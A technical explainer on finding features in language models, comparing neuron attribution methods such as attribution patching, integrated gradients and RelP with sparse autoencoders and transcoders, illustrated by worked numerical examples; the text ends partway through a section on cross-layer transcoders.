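# Neuron attribution and sparse autoencoders as ways of finding features in language models

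## What are neurons, features and attribution?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training sets the network's billions of numerical weights automatically, so even its makers do not know in advance which parts do what. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out by looking for the internal units behind a given behaviour, such as naming a capital city or matching a verb to its subject, and then changing those units to see whether the behaviour changes too.

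Researchers must first choose which units to study. One option is the model's own small computing units, its neurons. The other is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites the model's internal activity as a handful of active "features" out of many thousands, and to study those features instead. For several years most researchers preferred features because single neurons seemed too muddled to interpret. Then *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons could do much the same job with about as few units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many features of the transcoder, a close relative of the SAE, are near copies of single neurons.

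### Inside a transformer layer

Almost all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers: hundreds of them in a small model, tens of thousands in some large ones. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add their output to it, so after layer *l* the vector is

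r(l) = r(l−1) + attention output(l) + MLP output(l)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, while the stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

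The neurons sit inside the MLP. In an older model such as GPT-2, each one multiplies the incoming vector by a set of weights and passes the total through a nonlinear function. Most newer models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use a gated version that Shazeer introduced in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Here neuron *i* has two sets of input weights, gate_i and up_i, and its activation is

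a_i = SiLU(gate_i · x) × (up_i · x)

where x is the residual stream vector after a rescaling step and the dot stands for the dot product. SiLU(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, which comes out close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative. Suppose gate_i · x is 2 and up_i · x is 3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.3. Change the 3 to −3 and the activation becomes −5.3. Change the 2 to −4 and SiLU gives about −0.07, which leaves almost nothing whatever the other factor is. The gate is shut.

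Each neuron has one fixed output vector, down_i, and the MLP adds a_i × down_i to the residual stream for every neuron in the layer. So a neuron's entire effect at a given token is to add or subtract some amount of one vector. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) wrote the MLP output of ungated models as a sum of these scaled vectors, then looked at which tokens each vector makes more likely. One vector in GPT-2, for example, makes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi" more likely.

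The subtraction matters for gated neurons because one neuron can have two opposite effects. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron whose gate weights match "a verb comes next" and whose other input weights and output vector both match the word "review". When a verb is due, the neuron makes "review" more likely if it is already a candidate, and less likely if the residual stream points away from it. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count every gated neuron as two units, one for each sign.

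### Polysemantic neurons and the turn to dictionaries

Researchers studying image models found some neurons that were easy to describe, such as curve detectors. They also found one that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several things with no obvious connection is called polysemantic. Neurons in language models looked even harder to describe. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

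MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues had reasons to hope that the neurons in these layers would be interpretable, since there are typically four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions, and their activation function should encourage interpretability. But they could interpret few of the neurons, mostly ones very early in the model that respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

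Superposition became the popular explanation. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread across many neurons. A space can have only one exactly perpendicular direction per dimension, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active concept also produces weak signals for other concepts, which is called interference. If each concept is rare, two are seldom active at once, so interference causes little trouble.

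"Toy Models of Superposition" showed superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. A network had to compress the values of five made-up concepts, x, into two numbers, h = Wx, and then recover them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. As the concepts became rarer, it started storing extra ones at angles to each other. A purely linear version never did this because it couldn't filter out the interference between concepts. These experiments prove that superposition can happen, but they don't show how much of it a real language model contains.

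If concepts do outnumber neurons, each concept can't have its own neuron, so researchers need a longer list of directions, called a dictionary. An SAE is a way to learn one. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Gao and colleagues scaled the method up to GPT-4's residual stream in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Transcoders, which are trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, appeared the same year, by which time few researchers in this area started from neurons.

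Superposition is only one theory of what causes the polysemanticity that researchers observe, though, and Bricken and colleagues found polysemanticity without it. They trained models so sparse that superposition was impossible, and single neurons still responded to mixtures. They explain this with an example that has four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by its own distinct token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favors the neuron that responds to both.

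So a polysemantic neuron alone is weak evidence that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Cammarata goes much further in the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field misread the classic examples and that most neurons in current models have one main function. Cammarata was one of the researchers who found the circuit that first illustrated superposition.

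Elhage, Bricken and their colleagues use "feature" both for something the model represents and for a unit that an SAE has learned. Researchers dispute whether the two coincide, so it helps to call the first a "concept" and the second a "feature".

### Choosing a basis and choosing a score

Neuron attribution and SAEs answer different questions, so it is slightly misleading to present them as rival methods, as people often do. An SAE provides a basis, meaning a set of units for describing the model's activity. The model's neurons are another basis. Attribution scores units by how much each contributed to a chosen output. The other common kind of score measures only how active a unit is, or how well its activity tracks some property of the text.

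The most direct way to measure a unit's contribution is ablation, which means replacing its activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, and running the model again to see what changes. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, mention an image classifier in which removing a single "snow" unit cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent. Activation patching refines this method by taking the replacement value from a second input, so that it is a value the model actually produces, which zero may not be. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) pair "The teacher" with "The teachers", swap one unit's activation from the second text into the first, and measure how far the model moves from "is" towards "are".

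Ablation requires a separate run of the model for each unit. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so testing each neuron at one token takes 36,864 runs, and current models are far bigger. Attribution methods instead estimate all the contributions at once using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each unit.

Either kind of score works with either basis, and researchers have used all four combinations:

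- **Neurons, by firing.** Feucht and Bau describe a method called sparse probing, which trains a classifier that may look at only a few neurons. With a limit of one, the search can turn up a single neuron whose activity separates Python code from other text.
- **Neurons, by contribution.** Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and ranked its neurons by their share in the model's leading answers.
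- **Features, by firing.** Bricken and colleagues collected the passages on which each SAE feature is active and used them to work out what the feature stands for.
- **Features, by contribution.** Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on a small model, Pythia-70M, and then estimated how much each feature affected the choice between a singular and a plural verb.

Using an SAE does not remove the need for attribution. For any token, an SAE gives a list of active features and their strengths, but not their effects on the output. Later layers may make almost no use of a strongly active feature for the answer in question, while a weakly active one can change which of two close candidates the model picks. Finding out which features caused an output therefore requires scoring their contributions, just as with neurons.

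A fair comparison of bases should therefore use the same score for each. Arora and colleagues criticise an influential 2025 paper on circuit tracing by Ameisen and colleagues for not doing this. The paper traced behaviour through transcoder features with a gradient-based method, but for neurons it reported only a version that kept those with the highest activations. If neurons did worse, the cause could be the neurons themselves or the cruder way of picking them.

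Once researchers have scored the units, they usually keep the top ones, along with the connections between them, and call the result a circuit. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines a circuit as a part of the network's computation graph that accounts for how the model does a task. The graph's nodes can be whole layers, attention heads, neurons or features. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure what fraction of the behaviour remains. This fraction is called the circuit's faithfulness. A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every unit ablated.

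### Three things that papers call a "neuron"

In the strict sense, a neuron is one hidden unit of the MLP, and its activation is a_i in the formula above, taken after the nonlinearity and before the output vectors are applied. Arora and colleagues use the word this way, as do Shabalin and Piotrowski.

Other papers use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the MLP's output, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Coordinate *j* of the output is a sum over all the layer's neurons of each neuron's activation times the *j*th entry of its output vector, so in small GPT-2 each of the 768 output coordinates combines all 3,072 neurons. In a third group of papers, a neuron is a coordinate of the residual stream, which also mixes in the contributions of every earlier layer.

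The hidden units have a special status that the other two lack, and a thought experiment from Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper shows why. If we rotate the residual stream, so that every coordinate becomes a mixture of the old ones, and adjust each matrix that feeds into the stream or takes input from it to compensate, the model's outputs stay the same for every text. Nothing in the architecture favours one set of coordinates for the residual stream over another, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something.

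The trick fails for the hidden units, because the nonlinearity acts on each number separately. Suppose two hidden units have inputs (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The same holds in a gated MLP, where SiLU and the multiplication also act on each number separately. Because the architecture singles out these axes, researchers say that the hidden units form a privileged basis. This makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee it, as polysemantic neurons show. *Toy Models of Superposition* treats a privileged basis as only the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

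In real models, a few coordinates of the residual stream stand out, although theory predicts that none should. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model reached extreme values. They suspect the cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size for each weight separately. Models trained with random rotations built into the stream performed just as well, which suggests that the extreme coordinates are a by-product of training and that the model doesn't need them.

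These differences in meaning explain several apparent contradictions in the evidence. Marks and colleagues found that circuits of "neurons" had to be far larger than circuits of SAE features, but a footnote in their paper defines a neuron as any coordinate direction, whether or not it follows a nonlinearity. Many readers took the result to apply to neurons in general. When Arora and colleagues reran the comparison with the hidden units, this change alone closed much of the gap. They hypothesize that the privileged basis is the reason.

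The confusion can also make neurons look better than the evidence supports. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) found that SAEs struggled to match a "neuron" baseline, and Mueller and colleagues also found SAE features no better than "neurons" for locating particular concepts. But Chaudhary and Geiger's neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, and Mueller and colleagues' are the plain dimensions of whichever hidden vector a method starts from. The SAEs did poorly, because they failed to improve on a basis that there is little theoretical reason to favor, but these results are not evidence that MLP neurons would have done any better.

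## How does attribution score a neuron?

To compute an attribution score, researchers first reduce the model's output to a single number, m. For the text "The parents", m might be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". When there is no natural pair of answers to compare, Arora and colleagues use the sum of the five highest logits. Researchers also need a baseline, the value that replaces the neuron's activation in ablation or activation patching.

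### Ablation and the gradient shortcut

For a neuron with activation a and baseline a′, ablation measures

effect = m(a) − m(a′)

where m(a′) is the output with the neuron held at a′. Every later layer responds to the change, so the result includes all the indirect routes by which the neuron affects the output.

The simplest way to avoid a separate run for every neuron is to assume that m changes in a straight line as the activation changes. The slope of that line is the gradient ∂m/∂a, so the estimate is

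score = (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

With a baseline of zero, a neuron's score is the gradient times its activation. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds them for every neuron in one backward pass. Scoring all the neurons takes one forward and one backward pass, plus a second forward pass if the baseline comes from another text. Researchers call the two-text version attribution patching, because it approximates activation patching.

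The gradient shortcut fails when the output doesn't change linearly with the activation. Suppose a neuron affects the output through m(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), which rises until a = 1 and then stays at 1. If the activation is 2, ablating the neuron to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the curve is flat at a = 2, so the gradient is 0 and the neuron gets a score of 0, the same as a neuron with no effect.

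Real models are nonlinear in other ways too. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared attribution patching with activation patching on the connections between model components. The correlation was fairly weak (R² = 0.27), and attribution patching overestimated the effects by about a factor of two. One possible cause was layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this on a version of GPT-2 Small without layer normalisation and found that attribution patching was no more accurate.

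Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, worked out where the error comes from. If δ is the change in a neuron's activation, the leading error is ½ × δ² × m″(a), where m″ measures how sharply m curves. This curvature could come from the component's own nonlinearity (local curvature) or from the rest of the network downstream. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting the scores with only the local curvature produced errors above 750 per cent, which was worse than not correcting them.

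The size of the error depends heavily on the task. Zhang and Wang took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. When the model had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name, the error ranged from 15 to 22 per cent across five models. On factual recall it ranged from 42 to 69 per cent. Part of that gap may be because the name task swaps two names in the text, while the factual task puts in a random token. Even in the name task, one attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution.

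Adding the curvature of the whole network to the estimate takes one extra backward pass. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the error from 19.8 to 8.4 per cent on the name task, but only from 53.2 to 50.5 per cent on factual recall. It also did little for neurons measured after the nonlinearity, where errors fell by 2 to 7 per cent. Zhang and Wang think this is because m is already close to a straight line in those activations. If so, that's good news for neuron attribution, but a small gain could also mean that curvature at one point can't reveal the remaining error. The toy neuron has this kind of error, because its curve is completely flat around a = 2.

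Attribution patching may approximate activation patching well in one model but poorly in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the two (r = 0.09) in π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) handles bends by averaging the slope over the whole path from the baseline to the actual activation:

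IG = (a − a′) × (average of ∂m/∂a between a′ and a)

For the toy neuron, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the path's length, 2, gives the true effect of 1.

In practice, researchers take the slope at a limited number of points, usually about ten. Each point needs its own backward pass, so IG takes roughly ten times as much compute as a plain gradient, and it still leaves some error. If we take the toy neuron's slope at 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2, only the first four of the ten points are on the rising part. The fifth is exactly at the corner, a = 1, where software normally sets ReLU's slope to zero, so the score is 2 × 4/10 = 0.8.

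IG was designed for a network's inputs, which complicates its use on neurons. If we move a single neuron along its path and leave everything else alone, IG gives the ablation effect, apart from the error from using a limited number of points. But this takes ten backward passes, while ablation takes one forward pass. IG only saves work if many neurons move at once, and then the slope for each neuron depends on the values of the others.

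Researchers have tried several ways of moving the activations. Marks and colleagues interpolate the activations directly, while another version interpolates the input tokens' vectors and computes the activations from those. In circuit tests on Llama 3.1 from the MIB benchmark, the average gap between the circuits' behaviour and the full model's was 0.10 when researchers interpolated the inputs and 0.16 when they interpolated the activations. Plain attribution patching did slightly better than both, at 0.08, so averaging more gradients isn't always an improvement. These tests scored connections between whole attention heads and MLP layers, so the best method for neurons could be different.

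### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats attribution as a problem of sharing out credit. It starts with the output m, calls all of it "relevance", and distributes it backwards one layer at a time so that the total stays the same. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, use LRP to measure how far a model's answer depends on an image and how far on the accompanying text. The basic rule they start from is

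R_j = Σ_i [ a_j W_ji / Σ_k a_k W_ki ] × R_i

where R_i is the relevance of unit i in the later layer, a_j is the activation of unit j in the earlier one, and W_ji is the weight between them. The fraction is unit j's share of everything that unit i received.

Suppose a unit with relevance 10 gets 2 from one input and 3 from another. Their shares are 2/5 and 3/5, so they receive relevance of 4 and 6. The rule can produce very large scores when inputs nearly cancel. If the two inputs contribute 5 and −4, the total is 1, and they receive relevance of 50 and −40. Some versions of LRP add a small constant to the denominator to limit these scores.

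For a linear layer, LRP's basic rule gives the same result as multiplying each activation by its gradient. The two methods differ at nonlinear operations, where an ordinary gradient can make relevance vanish or increase the total.

### RelP

RelP (short for relevance patching) runs LRP inside an ordinary backward pass, so it keeps the cost of a plain gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, and Arora and colleagues developed it at about the same time. The model runs forward as usual. On the way back, RelP treats part of each nonlinear operation as a constant, fixed at its current value:

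| Operation | Formula | What RelP does in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm (the rescaling step before each layer) | x_i / √(ε + mean of x²) | freezes the denominator |
| SiLU | z × sigmoid(z) | freezes sigmoid(z) |
| Attention | Σ_k A_k v_k | freezes the attention weights A_k |
| Product in a gated MLP | SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x) | halves the gradient to each factor |

RMSNorm shows why such rules are necessary. It divides a vector by its own typical size, so doubling the vector barely changes the result. Multiplying each coordinate by its ordinary gradient and adding up the products therefore gives almost exactly zero, and the relevance is lost. RelP freezes the denominator, so the operation just multiplies each coordinate by a constant and preserves the relevance.

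The rule for products is easiest to see with numbers. Take the gated neuron from the earlier example, with a gate input of 2, an up input of 3 and an activation of about 5.28. Suppose each unit of activation adds 0.5 to m. The neuron's relevance is then 5.28 × 0.5, or about 2.64, and RelP has to divide this between the two inputs:

- For the gate input, sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, so the slope of m is 0.88 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.32. Multiplying by the input of 2 gives 2.64.
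- For the up input, the slope is SiLU(2) × 0.5, or about 0.88. Multiplying by the input of 3 also gives 2.64.

Each factor is assigned the product's full relevance of 2.64, so the total is twice the neuron's relevance. The half rule instead sends 1.32 to each factor, which restores the total to 2.64. Without this rule, relevance would double at each gated MLP and be 1,024 times too large after ten of them.

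Splitting the credit evenly is reasonable, and IG from a baseline of zero would give the same split with the sigmoid frozen. But each input's score is then only half of its ablation effect, because setting either input to zero makes the neuron's output zero and removes the full 2.64. When units multiply each other, no method can fully meet both the goal of making scores add up to the total and the goal of making them predict the effect of removing an input.

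RelP can approximate activation patching far better than a plain gradient does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of sentences from the name task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. These figures are for entire MLP outputs rather than single neurons, and GPT-2 Large was an especially bad case for the plain gradient. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, and on the MIB tests of Llama 3.1, RelP only tied with plain attribution patching on average. Arora and colleagues argued for using RelP on single neurons based on their subject-verb agreement tests, where it beat IG with one backward pass instead of ten.

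Because RelP freezes the attention weights, it gives a neuron no credit for changing which tokens a later attention layer attends to, even if that is the neuron's main effect. A related method, AttnLRP, avoids this by sending half of the relevance through the attention weights. RelP also gives the toy neuron a score of 0 at a = 2, as the plain gradient did, because the ReLU is off there and RelP freezes it in that state. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note another drawback, that someone has to choose suitable rules for each new architecture.

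### Baselines and connections

A neuron's score can vary greatly with the baseline. In a paired comparison, the baseline is the neuron's activation on a second text that differs in one respect, such as having "The parent" instead of "The parents". In an unpaired comparison, the baseline is zero. Suppose our gated neuron has an activation of 5.28 on the first text and 4.28 on the second, and an influence of 0.5 on m. Its unpaired score is 2.64, but its paired score is 0.5. If it fired equally on both texts, its paired score would be 0.

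Pairs of texts are good for isolating what distinguishes a singular subject from a plural one, but they hide neurons that both texts need, such as one that detects that a verb comes next. Researchers also have to guess which contrast matters and write texts that differ only in that respect. Arora and colleagues point out that making such pairs is often impossible for natural text, and they use the unpaired version of attribution to trace single prompts.

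Attribution can also score the connection, or edge, from one neuron to another. The method is the same, except that the later neuron's activation takes the place of m:

edge score = (source activation) × (gradient of the target's activation with respect to the source's)

Arora and colleagues then convert the source neuron's contribution into a share of the output by dividing it by the target's activation and multiplying by the target's relevance. If the source contributes 1.32 of the target's activation of 5.28, it supplies a quarter of that activation. A quarter of the target's relevance of 2.64 is 0.66, so 0.66 of the output flows along the edge between them.

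An early neuron can affect a later one directly or through neurons in the layers between. To measure only the direct effect, Arora and colleagues block the gradient at the intervening MLP layers. Otherwise the score for an edge between two neurons would include influence that also belongs to edges through other neurons. Scoring only direct effects gave more faithful circuits in their tests. They computed edges only among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, since even these can have up to 500,000 connections between them.

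### High activation and high relevance

With a zero baseline, a neuron's score is its activation times its influence on the output. A neuron with an activation of 5 and an influence of 0.01 scores 0.05, while one with an activation of 0.5 and an influence of 2 scores 1.

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, looked at what this means for finding neurons that specialise in a language. They ran Llama 2 7B on English, Chinese and Vietnamese texts and used LRP to give each neuron a relevance score on each text. (They count each column of the MLP's weight matrices as a neuron, which is a looser definition than usual.) For each language they then computed the kurtosis of a neuron's scores,

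kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

where μ is the mean of the relevance scores R and σ their standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a neuron has little relevance on most texts and a great deal on a few. Le and Li picked the neurons with unusually high kurtosis in one language compared with the others, and set their outputs to zero. As a comparison, they did the same with neurons that an older method, LAPE, selects by how often they activate in each language.

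The results for Vietnamese were very different. Accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test was 37.2 per cent before any masking. Masking the neurons that CRANE selected lowered it to 22.3 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy was 38.3 per cent with the LAPE neurons masked and 36.0 per cent with the same number of random neurons masked. So on this test, the model didn't need the neurons whose activity was most typical of Vietnamese.

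The word "specific" may overstate the result, however, because masking the Vietnamese set also cut the English score from 45.8 to 35.2 per cent and the Chinese score from 34.7 to 28.2. The Chinese set failed, since masking it lowered the Chinese score only to 33.1 per cent, while masking random neurons lowered it to 31.7. CRANE also differs from LAPE in two ways, because it uses relevance instead of activation and kurtosis instead of frequency. The experiment therefore shows that the two procedures select different neurons with different effects, but not how much of the difference comes from relevance alone.

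### What a score leaves out

Each score is specific to one text and one choice of m. A neuron that matters for choosing "are" over "is" may have no effect on whether the next word is a verb. Averaging over many texts gives a more general picture, but it can hide differences in a neuron's score from text to text. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team found connections with positive scores on some examples of a task and negative scores on others. The team recomputed the scores on random resamples of the data and discarded connections whose sign kept changing. Its circuits were among the closest matches to the full models in the competition.

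A harder problem is that units can substitute for each other. In a two-neuron version of the toy example, m(a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) and both activations are 1, so the output is 1. If we ablate either neuron, the other keeps the output at 1, so each has an ablation effect of 0. If we ablate both, the output falls to 0. Ablating one neuron at a time therefore misses the two neurons that produce the entire output, and so does the plain gradient. IG gives each neuron a score of ½ if both activations move from 0 to 1 together.

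To rule out such surprises, researchers would have to ablate every combination of units. That takes 2ⁿ runs for n units, or over a billion for 30 neurons. Nobody does this, so a low score doesn't prove that a neuron is irrelevant.

High scores also need checking. Arora and colleagues sorted the top neurons for the question about Dallas into six groups by their apparent meaning, and multiplied each group's activations by a constant to see whether the answer changed. Five of the groups could change the model's top answer. The sixth, which seemed to stand for the concept "state", could not, even though its neurons had high scores. It may still affect the answer's probability without changing which answer comes first, but the scores and labels were not enough to predict the result.

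### Learning the scores

If the aim is to find a small set of units that preserves a behaviour, one could train the scores to do precisely that. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, published such a method in September 2026. Each training step uses a text, a paired text and a random budget k. Every unit receives a mixture of its activations on the two texts:

mixture = α × (activation on the original) + (1 − α) × (activation on the paired text)

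where α = sigmoid(score + c), and the method sets c so that the α values of all units add up to k. The model then runs with these mixtures. Gradient descent raises the scores of units that would have helped preserve the original answer, relative to the rest. Because k changes at every step, the same scores have to work for small circuits and large ones. The result is a single ranking in which each circuit contains all the smaller ones, like a set of Russian dolls.

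The method is closer to the older ones than it looks. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that after one step of simple gradient descent, the expected scores are a weighted version of IG, shifted to average zero. Further training can capture more than IG does because it tests units in many combinations and adjusts the scores based on the results. This gives it some chance of detecting that two units back each other up, although it can't try every combination.

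On the MIB leaderboard for circuits made of connections, Matryoshka attribution has an average score of 5.6, and the next best entry has 1.95. The score averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, and a circuit that behaved exactly like the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits give the right answer a much larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model does, because they leave out components that push towards the wrong answer. Such circuits are useful for finding what helps the model answer correctly, but less useful for explaining how it behaves, including its mistakes.

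Arora, Acharya and colleagues recognise this problem and add a second measure, compactness, which rewards small circuits that still rank the original answer above the answer for the paired text. On this measure, their standard method mostly loses its lead over IG. It is sometimes ahead and sometimes slightly behind across circuits made of neurons, SAE features and other units. A version that trains more on small budgets beats IG on compactness but loses some of its advantage on the first measure.

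Learning the scores takes a training run for each task. Training used 500 examples to score whole attention heads and MLP layers, and 5,000 to score connections or single neurons, with one backward pass per example. IG used the same number of backward passes in the neuron tests, so the gains there don't come from extra computation. But the learned scores describe a task as a whole and depend on paired texts. Explaining a model's answer to one particular prompt still requires a method such as RelP, which needs only that prompt and a single backward pass.

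## How does a sparse autoencoder find features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to reproduce a language model's activation vectors, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The SAE usually has far more hidden units than each vector has entries, so reproducing the vector would be easy if it could use them all, but training allows only a few to be active at a time. Each hidden unit is a feature, and the limit on active units makes training favour features whose directions help to rebuild many different activations.

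### Training step by step

Researchers pick one place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 7 or the neurons of one MLP. They run the model on a large amount of text and save the vector at that place for each token. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion vectors from their one-layer model, because more data seemed to make the features sharper and easier to interpret.

The SAE's encoder gives every feature a score:

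p = W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc

Here x is the saved vector, W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature, and b_dec and b_enc are learned constants. A selection rule then sets most of the scores to zero, which leaves the feature activations, f. The decoder turns these back into a vector:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce

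loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + sparsity penalty

where the first term is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The penalty depends on the selection rule:

| Rule | Features that stay active | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | all those with a positive score | λ × the sum of the activations |
| TopK | the k with the highest scores | none |
| JumpReLU | those whose score is above their own learned threshold | λ × the number of active features |

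A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. With the L1 penalty, training could lower the loss just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, so researchers fix the length of each direction at 1. Some features stop firing altogether during training. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of these dead features to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

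Suppose x is (2, 2.5) and the SAE has four features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the encoder uses the same directions and the constants are zero. The scores are the dot products of x with each direction, which are 2, 2.5, 3.2 and 0.1. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the third feature, and the decoder outputs 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, 2.56). The error, (0.08, −0.06), has a squared length of 0.01, compared with 10.25 for x itself, so this one feature reconstructs x almost exactly.

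ReLU would keep all four features because all the scores are positive, and the reconstruction would be (4, 5), twice as large as it should be. The encoder could avoid this by learning to add −2.6 to every score. That would set every feature except the third to zero, but it would also reduce the third from 3.2 to 0.6. JumpReLU with a threshold of 2.6 sets the same three features to zero and leaves the third at 3.2. A ReLU encoder can compensate with larger weights, but the L1 penalty still lowers its activations. If the ideal activation of a feature is a, minimising (a − f)² + λf gives f = a − λ/2, which is too low by λ/2.

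Researchers describe a trained SAE mainly by three numbers. Its width is the number of features in the dictionary. Its L0 is the average number of features active per token, which for TopK is normally just k. Its FVU, or fraction of variance unexplained, measures the reconstruction error:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − mean of x‖²

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and always outputting the average vector would give an FVU of 1. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured FVUs of 0.125 and 0.148 for public SAEs on two layers of the small model Pythia-70M. The SAEs have a width of 32,768 and a k of 16. FVU treats every direction in the vector alike, so an SAE with a low FVU can still miss a small component that the model relies on heavily.

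### Transcoders and circuit tracing

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how the model computes later activations from them. Thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, lie between a feature before an MLP and a feature after it. A gradient can measure the connection between the two features on one text, but the result may not hold for another.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this by training a sparse network to replace the MLP. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it takes in the MLP's input and tries to produce the MLP's output:

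loss = ‖MLP(x) − transcoder(x)‖² + λ × the sum of the activations

At a given token, the direct contribution of an earlier feature i to the score of a later feature j is then

(activation of i) × (decoder direction of i · encoder direction of j)

Only the activation depends on the text. If the dot product is 0.4, feature i contributes 1.2 when its activation is 3 and 0.2 when its activation is 0.5. Researchers can calculate the dot product from the weights alone, so they can learn something about what activates a feature without running any text. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond to European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

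A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets each feature contribute to several layers. A feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer, and can then add to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer *l* is

ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l) f(k), summed over layers k = 1 to l

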